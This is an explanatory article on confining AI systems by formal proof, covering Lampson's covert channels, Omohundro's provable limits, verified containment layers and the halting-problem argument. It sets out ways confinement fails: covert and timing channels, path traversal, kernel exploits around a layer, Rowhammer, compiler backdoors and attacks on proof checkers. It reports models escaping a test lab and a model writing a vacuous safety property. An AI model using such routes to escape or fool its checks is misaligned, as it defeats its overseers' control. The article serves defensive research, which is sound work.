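# Confining an AI by proof: limits on running time, computing power and communication, and how a confined system can be studied

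## What it means to confine an AI by proof

In computer security, confining a program means running it within stated limits on what it may use and what it may pass to the outside. The idea comes from the shared computers of the early 1970s. Researchers later applied it to artificial intelligence, where the confined program may be more capable than the people running it and nobody can be sure of its goals. Confinement by proof is the strict version, in which designers write the limits in a formal language and prove mathematically that the program cannot exceed them, whatever it does. Safety then depends on the limits and the machinery that enforces them rather than on the AI's goals.

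### Lampson's problem

The confinement problem got its name from Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagined a customer running somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files the customer had not granted it. It was harder to stop the program from passing on data it had properly received. A customer who gets wrong answers from a service has them as evidence and can ask for restitution, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

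In Lampson's best-known example, a service hides data in the amount it charges, which its owner sees because he has to get a copy of the bill. If a bill can be any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, the service and its owner can agree in advance what each amount means, and a single bill can then convey any one of 1,024 messages. That is ten bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In general, a signal with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be much harder.

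A channel is any route by which information enters or leaves the confined program, and its capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits per message or per second. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which revisits Lampson's bill for today's AI agents, bounds the total leak by the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. For example, twenty ten-bit bills can leak at most 200 bits.

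Lampson sorted the leaks he could think of into three classes:

- Storage channels run through anything the operating system stores that the service can alter and an outside program can inspect, at once or later. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious case.
- Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out, as the bill is, and the service loads something extra onto them.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. The service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program running alongside can read the pattern from the slowdown of the machine.

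A service can leak data through a storage channel without writing anything. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. If the service opens a file for reading, the owner's attempt to write to it fails, and the owner can treat that failure as a signal. With three such files, one for the data and two serving as clocks so that sender and receiver take turns, the service can send a stream of bits.

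Noise does not close a covert channel either. Lampson noted that if a program has any effect on the machine, however faint, standard coding methods can use it to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel, because one program can detect when another makes it wait.

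Lampson assumed that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. The simplest further rule is total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. He thought this impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system is a call. He instead proposed a rule he named transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Under another rule, masking, the caller determines everything the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels.

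Masking requires the customer to write the bill. Lampson granted that this seems absurd at first, but pointed out that in industrial purchasing the vendor already publishes its prices, the buyer works out the sum, and the vendor may turn the order down. For covert channels, the operating system must enforce masking, perhaps by slowing the program or adding spurious disk traffic, so that the load an outsider sees depends on the customer's specification and not on the private data. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the capacity of the covert channels.

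In his note, Lampson wanted to confine an *arbitrary* program, by which he meant that any program, once confined, would be unable to leak. He accepted that many programs might stop working under such conditions. The operating system has to block every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### From a leaky service to a capable AI

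The philosopher David Chalmers asked how to "leakproof" the singularity, the hypothesised runaway growth of machine intelligence. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, answered by treating this as Lampson's confinement problem applied to an AI. He framed the AI confinement problem as keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware so that it cannot harm humankind, while people still get some benefit from it. He adopted Lampson's rules of total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement unchanged.

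Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel. The fan that cools the AI's processor is a covert channel if the AI controls it, since the AI could vary the fan's speed to send Morse code. Yampolskiy credits Lampson with only these two types and omits storage channels. The omission may be harmless for a machine alone in a sealed room, but an AI that shares disks, caches or logs with other programs has storage channels like any other program.

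Confining an AI instead of an ordinary program also changes who needs protecting. Lampson's customer wanted to keep data secret, and the harm was done once the program's owner could read it. With a capable AI, the outside world is at risk, and the AI's output is the hazard even when it contains no secret. Confinement therefore has to control the whole boundary, meaning every point at which the confined system can affect the outside. Yampolskiy offered his protocol as a way to delay harm, and thought long-term secure confinement of such a system unlikely.

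*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from considerable uncertainty about the properties, capabilities and motivations of future AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with the full range of human abilities). A sensible team would test such a system before using it, and would need a safe place to do so. Here, "confined system" means an AI that its keepers assume is capable but do not assume is well-intentioned.

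### What to prove: Omohundro's list

Lampson's rules limit what a program can tell. They place no limit on how much of the machine it takes over or how long it runs. Omohundro, in *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure*, a conference talk of 2011, proposed to start with deliberately limited systems and to use mathematical proof to guarantee the limits. The slides in which Omohundro set out the desired properties have five:

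- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- No computation that it starts breaks any of these limits.

The choice of properties follows from Omohundro's view of what goal-directed systems tend to do. His example is a robot built to win at chess. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play. It also has reason to seek more hardware, extra copies of itself and better algorithms, because each would let it play more and better chess. Each of the first four properties prevents one of these behaviors. The fifth prevents a program from staying within every limit itself while launching a second program that ignores them all. It extends Lampson's transitivity rule from secrets to hardware and running time.

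In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) argued that designers can in principle impose such constraints on any system, whatever its utility function, the formula that ranks the outcomes it pursues. As a general fallback, he proposed that the system shut itself down if anything measurable about its surroundings leaves tightly specified bounds. These constraints would severely restrict the system's environment, at least at first. The abstract of *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, the journal paper that came out of this work, describes "provably safe but limited" systems. Omohundro meant them as a first stage that would help to design less restricted successors.

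A designer has to replace the word "specified" in this list with numbers. The simplest shutdown condition is a deadline, a fixed number of steps or seconds after which something outside the system stops the run. The simplest resource limit is a compute cap, a fixed ceiling on the arithmetic operations or the hardware a run may use. No item deals directly with what the program may communicate to people, so limits on communication have to draw on Lampson and the capacity of channels.

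### Specification, proof and trusted base

A specification is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what must always hold. It could require that a program halt by step one billion on every input, but "the program stops in reasonable time" is too vague to be a specification. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification in every case the mathematical model covers, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody ran.

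A proof can cover a program that nobody understands. Suppose a supervisor program has a counter that starts at one billion. It executes one instruction of the confined program, subtracts one from the counter, and repeats until the counter reaches zero, when it stops for good. If the confined program cannot change the counter, it runs for at most a billion instructions. The proof is about the supervisor's few lines of code, so nobody has to read the confined program, which could be a chess engine or a superintelligence.

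Writing the specification is harder than it looks, as Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, shows. Rushby wanted to verify security kernels, small cores of an operating system that contain everything the system's security depends on. The goal was complete isolation between users of one machine. Write i for everything the users put in, R(i) for the sequence of outputs that results, and a subscript c for the part belonging to user c. His first specification was:

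for every user c and all inputs i and j, if i_c = j_c then R(i)_c = R(j)_c.

Rushby began with a natural definition, that what each user sees depends only on what that user put in, but he had to give it up. On a shared machine, one user's outputs stay unchanged while the machine works for somebody else, and the length of the wait can depend on what the other person is doing. This creates a covert channel, which Rushby judged simple kernels unable to exclude completely. He therefore weakened the requirement by collapsing every run of repeated outputs, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, and requiring only that the collapsed sequences agree. He then relaxed it again to allow for a user who crashes the machine for everybody. A kernel can meet the final specification and still leak information through timing, so the phrase "proved secure" means little to a reader who hasn't seen the specification.

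The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold in the real machine. Course notes from CS 161, a computer security class at Berkeley, add that a component outside the trusted base cannot defeat the system's security goals even if it behaves maliciously. The notes also distinguish "trusted" from "trustworthy", since a system may rely on a component that doesn't deserve it. Because a flaw in a trusted component could defeat the system's security goals, designers try to keep the trusted base small.

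Confining an AI by proof aims to guarantee limits on what it can do without having to trust the AI itself. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a minimal software framework through which a language model takes actions. The paper represents the AI as a procedure with no body that might return any action of the permitted type, and proves that, whichever action it returns, the framework lets through only events the policy allows. The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions that tie the abstract model to the working software, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface, the proof tool and its compiler, and a short piece of code that hands over the AI's choices. It does not include the language model, its training, its prompts or its strategy. In *Kairos* (2026), a security design for AI agents, the trusted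 components are similarly the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, and the design assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial.

### Wanting, watching and limiting

People who call an AI safe may mean that it has no harmful goals, that people or programs are watching it, or that it cannot exceed some limit. These claims are often conflated, but they need different evidence. Confinement by proof concerns only the claim about limits.

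Omohundro's slides make nearly the same division, into internal preferences, external forces and internal constraints. He groups sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment) with monitoring and policing, and reserves proofs for the constraints. Moon and Varshney's ranking of safety methods suggests why he separates sandboxes from proofs, even though both are meant to limit a system. They grade each method by the range of cases its guarantee covers. Adversarial testing and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning get the lowest grade, because they cover only what somebody has tried. Training methods get a middle grade at best, for covering the kinds of input their designers stipulated. Verified containment gets the top grade because it covers every action the interface admits. An ordinary sandbox belongs in the lowest grade with testing, because nobody has proved that it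 holds. Moon and Varshney are themselves proposing verified containment, and its top grade applies only to what crosses the boundary, not to whether the AI tells the truth, for instance. The ranking still seems right as an ordering by coverage.

Limits that have not been proved to hold have done poorly lately. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agreed that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, will not contain a modern agent with hacking skills. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert discusses two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in 2026 to look for information that might help them complete the test. If that explanation is correct, the models got past a limit without any wish to do harm, which is one reason to keep claims about motives separate from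 claims about limits.

Watching and limiting are easy to confuse because the same software may do both. In *Kairos*, a monitor decides which of an agent's actions to release. This is watching, and the monitor's decisions can be wrong. The design also imposes a limit by guaranteeing that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, however the agent behaves and however the monitor decides. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly. Its isolation condition concerns how the system is organised and does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

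Limiting what an AI can do does not show that it has good intentions. *Airlock* (2026), a design that uses hardware to keep an agent's supervisor out of the agent's reach, makes no guarantee about the intent behind actions its policy permits. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a harmful one. *Airlock* also does not claim to close every timing and covert channel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training mainly reduces the likelihood of failure, while a limit caps the damage to the extent that the designer has put it in the right place.

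Omohundro thought that even an AI that sincerely wanted to stay within its limits would need the proof. Such a system might fail to find actions that keep it inside them, and it would obey the limits as it understood them, which may not be how its designers understood them. He also wanted the system to have the right motives, because one with a reason to break out would look for places where the proof's model of the machine is wrong.

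## What a proof of confinement establishes and what it assumes

A proof of confinement shows that no action the AI takes can cause a forbidden effect, provided certain assumptions about the machine hold. Moon and Varshney's containment verification is a good case study because their paper explains the proof and the assumptions in equal detail.

### An AI that may do anything

An AI agent acts through ordinary code. The language model produces text, a parser turns the text into an action such as "read this file", and other software, which Moon and Varshney call the containment layer, carries out the action or refuses it. Every action belongs to a type, which is a fixed list of the forms an action can take. If the type has two forms, Write(path, text) and Done, the AI can only request one of those two, supplying the path and text for Write.

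Moon and Varshney's proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about programs. The verifier can use only the type of the procedure's return value, so it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every value of that type. Programmers call this technique havoc.

The layer only has to check each action as it arrives, so nobody has to predict what the AI will do. No general method can make that prediction for arbitrary programs.

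### Three writes in one folder

Take an invented layer that lets an AI write at most three files, all of them in the folder /work. The proof starts from an abstract model of the layer, a toy version that leaves out everything except what matters for safety. Here the model's state is a single number n, the count of writes so far, which starts at 0. It has two rules:

- If the AI asks to write a file in /work and n is below 3, the model produces the event "wrote that file" and n goes up by one.
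- On any other action, the model produces the event "nothing" and n stays the same.

The policy is a condition on a single step, which Moon and Varshney write as Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before the step, a the AI's action, e the event and s′ the state afterwards. In the example, a write event must have a path in /work, happen only when n is below 3, and raise n by one. A "nothing" event must leave n unchanged. Both rules satisfy this policy whatever the AI asks for. Since n starts at 0 and counts every write, a fourth write is impossible in the model.

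Real code seldom looks like its model. Suppose the programmer stored the number of permits left, k, which starts at 3 and falls by one at each write. To connect the code with the model, the designer supplies a refinement relation, a statement of which states of the code match which states of the model. Here the relation is n + k = 3. A similar relation matches events, so that a real write to a path matches the model's "wrote that file" for the same path. Dafny then has to confirm three facts:

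- **The starting states match.** At the start, n is 0 and k is 3, which add up to 3.
- **Every step of the code has a matching step in the model.** The code writes only if k is above 0. In that case n is below 3, so the model allows the write too. Then k falls by one, n rises by one, and the sum is still 3. If the code refuses, neither number changes.
- **Safety carries over.** If the model's step obeys the model's policy, the matching step of the code obeys the code's policy, which is to write only in /work and only with a permit left.

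The soundness theorem combines these facts. If the model is safe for every sequence of actions and the code refines the model, then the code is safe for every sequence of actions. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, using the recorded actions of an arbitrary AI. The starting states of the code and the model match. If the states match after some number of steps, then the next step of the code has a matching step in the model for the same action, and the states match again afterward. The model therefore has a run on the AI's exact sequence of actions that matches the code's run at every step. Every step in the model's run is safe, so every step of the code is safe.

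An AI that tries to get past the layer might produce this run:

| Action the AI asks for | Permits left (k) | Writes in the model (n) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write /work/a | 3 → 2 | 0 → 1 | write |
| Write /etc/passwd | 2 | 1 | nothing |
| Write /work/b | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | write |
| Write /work/c | 1 → 0 | 2 → 3 | write |
| Write /work/d | 0 | 3 | nothing |

The method also catches mistakes that tests could miss. Suppose the programmer forgot to make the code use up a permit when the AI overwrites an existing file. After one such write, n is 1 and k is still 3. Then n + k is 4, the states no longer match, and Dafny rejects the proof.

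Even a correct layer limits only what its policy covers, so the AI can still write a harmful program or a manipulative message to its three files.

### PocketFlow

PocketFlow, the software that Moon and Varshney verified this way, is a framework of about 100 lines. It represents an agent as a graph of steps and moves from one step to the next along the edge whose label matches the AI's action. The verified version accepts four kinds of action. It lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny compiled the verified code into Python for actual use. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

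Language models did most of the formal writing. A pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced the formal models, policies and proofs for two small agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dafny then took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent.

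A language model that can read the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, and the code would satisfy that specification whatever it did. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the pipeline write the safety property without access to the implementation. They also sabotaged the proofs, by deleting their contents or inserting a plausible error, and required Dafny to reject the sabotaged versions.

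These precautions did not catch everything. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with access to the code. The document agent kept its documents in its own list, while the template for the safety property had a list for tool calls. The language model detected this mismatch and left the tool list empty. The statement "every tool call is on the approved list" passed every check, but it was true only because the tool list was empty, so it protected nothing. The equivalent in the file-writing example would be a proof that every write in the log is in /work, for a layer that never logs its writes.

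*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that humans write the specifications with AI assistance, while AI writes the code and proofs. The empty guarantee is a good argument for this division of labor, because Dafny can check whether a proof matches a statement, but a person still has to notice that the statement is useless.

Mistakes elsewhere in the trusted base can also undo the guarantee. If the policy names the wrong folder, the layer will protect that folder instead of the intended one. A definition that mapped a real write to "nothing" in the model could make an unsafe layer look safe, and so could a bug in Dafny's verifier. A memory error in the parser or in the short piece of code that hands over the AI's choice might let the AI bypass the layer.

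### Effects that go around the layer

The theorem also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the AI can do to the outside world passes through the layer's interface and appears in the model as an event. The theorem does not cover direct Python calls, open network access, programs running at the same time, flaws in the operating system or hardware faults unless something forces them through the interface.

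Their own example of how it can fail is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that became known in April 2026 after nearly ten years and let an ordinary program take full control of the machine. Suppose an agent behind the file-writing layer runs code that exploits such a flaw, then changes /etc/passwd directly. The layer never receives a request, so it still has three permits and its log contains no forbidden event. The theorem is still true, but no practical guarantee remains, because the agent can now write as many files as it likes anywhere on the disk. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified layer inside an ordinary sandbox as well.

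An AI's chances of getting that far depend heavily on the interface. If the only way out is text that a parser turns into one of four actions, the AI needs a flaw in the parser, in one of the tools or in the machine that runs the model. If the AI has a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, it can try attacks on the kernel directly. Moon and Varshney write that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the layer is then only as safe as the shell. The approved list of tools has a related weakness, because the PocketFlow proof establishes that the AI calls only tools on the list but does not establish what those tools do.

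The model can also differ from the machine in how it treats file names. In the excerpts that Moon and Varshney published, the workspace rule tests whether a path starts with the workspace's path. If paths are plain text and nothing cleans them up beforehand, /work/../etc/passwd passes this test, but Linux takes the two dots to mean "go up one folder" and opens /etc/passwd. A link inside /work to a folder outside it has the same effect. Careful code around the layer can deal with both problems, but that code is then part of the trusted base.

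Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI systems become more capable. This is true of the theorem but less convincing for effect exclusivity, because a kernel flaw is harmless in practice if nobody can find it, and a more capable AI can find more flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs in open-source libraries that had gone undetected for years. Defenders can use the same skill to fix flaws first, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

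Omohundro warned that a system with a reason to break out would seek states that the model describes wrongly, and he gave an example from cryptography. Researchers had shown that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from another on the same computer by observing the processor's instruction cache, which they shared. The two machines were separate in the formal model, which didn't include the cache. Moon and Varshney's model also leaves out timing and side channels. A separate proof about the seL4 kernel addresses part of that problem by covering the flow of information between programs.

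Omohundro thought software could be constrained exactly, but physical systems only with some probability. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. If the layer has used up its permits, k is 0, or 000 in binary. If the leftmost bit then flips, k becomes 100, or 4, and the AI gets four more writes. The model doesn't include such a step. Engineers reduce these errors by duplicating parts. Omohundro mentions the Univac I, an early computer that did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit failed independently once in a billion calculations, both would fail together about once in a billion billion.

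That arithmetic assumes failures are accidents. Omohundro expected a hostile system to push the hardware away from its normal error rates. Attackers can already do this with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows it has no permission to change. Omohundro still thought existing hardware was probably reliable enough for purely computational systems, but he considered systems that act on the physical world a harder case.

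### Thompson's compiler and the shrinking trusted base

A program's source code can be flawless while the program that actually runs contains a back door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, and Omohundro used the example to show where proofs about source code stop. The trick exploits the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. Thompson's version goes roughly like this:

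1. Change the compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles Unix.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a clean copy of the compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Remove both changes from the source code and keep using the altered compiler.

Anyone who reads the source code of Unix or the compiler finds nothing wrong, and somebody could prove both correct. But every compiler built with the altered compiler still passes on the back door. PocketFlow is open to the same attack, because a tampered Dafny compiler could turn the verified layer into Python that does not enforce the policy.

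Omohundro's solution was to build trust up from a proof checker small enough for people to verify by hand. Checking a proof is simple, even if finding one may be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to the 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics. Running it still requires a Python interpreter, which is a far larger program. Omohundro's proposal avoids the interpreter by having people write and check the proof checker directly for the machine it will run on.

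Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, showed how much of this chain proofs can cover. Kumar wrote a small box for an oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions, and compiled it with the verified compiler CakeML. The resulting theorem is about the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A related project ran compiled programs, including the compiler itself, on Silver, a processor with its own correctness proof. Proof then replaced trust in the programmer's code, the compiler, the linker and the processor's design. Users still had to trust the commercial software that turned the design into a working circuit, the external memory and the formal requirements.

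The oracle box also shows why the requirements stay on that list. The AI's task was to factor a number n that is the product of two primes, but the specification on Kumar's slide accepts any p and q whose product is n. An AI could therefore pass by answering "1 and n", unless another part of the program rules that out. A proof down to the processor would only confirm that the machine accepts this useless answer, as specified. Kumar calls mismatches between the specification and the intended task specification gaps, and differences between the formal model and the real machine modelling gaps.

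Another way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove theorems about its output. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a run of a small Linux program from start to exit on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. Most such programs use a standard library called glibc, which runs a lot of code before the program itself begins. A single glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in a simpler library on a simpler processor.

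The theorem that Leip reports guarantees that every run that reaches the main program ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck before reaching the main program, so it is weaker than the phrase "complete run" suggests. It also assumes a particular processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. If the program were a containment layer, a hostile AI on the same machine would try to break that last assumption.

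Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes proofs about compiled programs but considers the remaining trusted surface "still huge", because it includes descriptions of how the processor and Linux behave, which people have to check by other means. Keles would like people to drop the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they have proved instead. Naming them matters because a kernel could meet Rushby's specification and still leak information through timing.

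The projects of Kumar and Leip cover fairly small programs on ordinary processors. Large AI models run on racks of specialized chips, which neither project covers. Confinement does not require a proof about the arithmetic on those chips, provided that every connection out of them ends at a verified gate. Engineers with access to the machine would have to check whether the hardware can affect the outside in any other way.

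### Making the AI supply the proof

Containment verification requires nothing of the AI, because the designers prove the layer correct once and that proof holds whatever the AI tries. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead let nothing out unless the AI proves that it is acceptable. Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, since, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false statement.

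A small prototype applies this to confinement using Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The user states what must be true before and after a program runs. The AI, inside its box, has to write the program in a very simple programming language and prove in Lean that it meets both conditions. If the proof fails, the program stays in the box. The verification burden, meaning how much more reasoning it takes to produce a proof once the program exists, was between 1.5 and 4.2 in what the prototype's developers describe as a toy setting. The language is so limited that the prototype satisfies Lampson's confinement rules almost automatically.

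This arrangement's main advantage is that it can cover what a program computes. The prototype can establish that a program sorts a list, while PocketFlow's layer can establish that the agent called an approved tool. But the arrangement needs a new specification for every task, and many programs will satisfy any one specification. An AI that has to deliver a correct sorting program can still choose among thousands of correct ones, and it might use that choice to pass on a message or make the program run slowly on certain inputs.

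An AI that supplies its own proofs also has a reason to attack the proof checker. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of how many open mathematical conjectures language models can prove, guarded against this. Its AI agents could run commands in their own copy of Lean, so they could have altered Lean itself, its mathematical library or the statement they had to prove. *OEIS Open* therefore let only the text of the proof leave the agent's container, a lightweight form of sandbox, and compiled it in another container with a clean copy of Lean. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles it, so a separate tool, SafeVerify, then checked each step again with a fresh copy of Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid.

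*OEIS Open* lists Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers as what must still be trusted. That is reasonable for a mathematics test but awkward for confinement, because the containers are the kind of ordinary sandbox that the proofs were supposed to replace. A hostile AI that cannot prove a false statement might instead submit a file that takes over the machine checking it. A safer design would use a verified checker and send it a finished proof in a plain format that contains no instructions to run.

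### What proofs cost

For years the main practical objection to such proofs was their cost. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers proved to match a formal specification. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the verification effort as about 22 person-years. Anthropic puts the effort at 20. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code, counting only non-recurring engineering. At that rate the kernel cost roughly $3 million, and the proof does not cover complex parts such as memory management, which the kernel leaves to other programs.

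*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* also cites a finding from the seL4 project that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much effort to verify. If designers can split it into ten equal parts and verify each separately, the total effort falls to about a tenth. Keeping a containment layer small therefore saves effort, and Moon and Varshney argue that a narrow interface also makes the guarantee stronger.

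AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that took a few weeks. They started with fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem establishes that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

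The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. No person will ever read these proofs, and nobody has to, because the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them mechanically.

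But comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years makes the improvement look larger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that a kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. They also assume that the program runs alone in a single thread, on models of Linux and RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem as saying that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them differently. Claude could not prove some theorems, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications too.

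Proofs of this kind are modest, but they fill a gap in containment verification. One of the bugs Claude found was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML, a common text format. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and attackers can often use this to run their own code. If a containment layer used a library with such a bug to parse the AI's output, the AI might be able to bypass the layer. A proof that the parser has no memory errors on any input of realistic size would close that route, at least on a machine that behaves as the proof assumes.

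Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that these and the choice of assumptions have become the bottleneck. Designers can test some of these against reality. In the same project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, which leaves several hundred disagreements, all of them known edge cases.

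Larger agent frameworks will be harder to model than PocketFlow. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The experiment led to 16 sets of corrections. Some fixed race conditions, which are errors that appear only when two parts of a program act at the same time in an unlucky order. Moon and Varshney's model doesn't include concurrency, so a proof in their style could succeed on a framework that still had such errors. In the file-writing example, two requests that arrive together could both be approved using the one remaining permit, which would give the AI a fourth write.

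## Limits on running time

A deadline is one of the simplest limits on an AI. A well-known proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence assumes that programs have unlimited time, and a deadline removes that premise. The proof comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all.

### The halting-problem argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues treat containment as a prediction problem. A control program receives a program R and its input D, determines whether running R on D will harm humans, then blocks the run if so and allows it otherwise. This requires a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and is always right, and they prove that no such checker exists.

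Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and makes the answer wrong, by looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever".

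Alfonseca and colleagues show that a harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and any input I.
2. Assume that some action harms humans and takes a finite time. Call it HarmHumans.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs P on I in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, carries out HarmHumans.
4. Running P in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when P stops on I.
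5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that P stops, and "harmless" means that P runs forever.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every P and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. Judging the machine would then mean judging every program. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that in practice, people waiting for the checker could not tell whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI.

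### Objections

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a checker that must be right about every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can still be proved. Engineers can likewise prove properties of the particular programs they write. CSER added that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That suggestion is less persuasive now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs.

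Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that approximate methods might work with a small error rate, and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which call for a general-purpose language and the whole state of the world as input.

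Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that people will design the machine, so the task is not to control one that might as well have come from outer space. Yampolskiy doubts that this helps in practice. Judging by attendance at a large conference, he estimates that about 1 percent of AI researchers work on safety. He calculates that even if they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, there would be a 91 percent chance that the first general AI came from people who hadn't built it to be safe.

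The estimate is rough, and the word "arbitrary" changes meaning partway through. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular machine, even one that nobody designed for safety. A limit enforced from outside also works as well on such a machine as on a carefully designed one.

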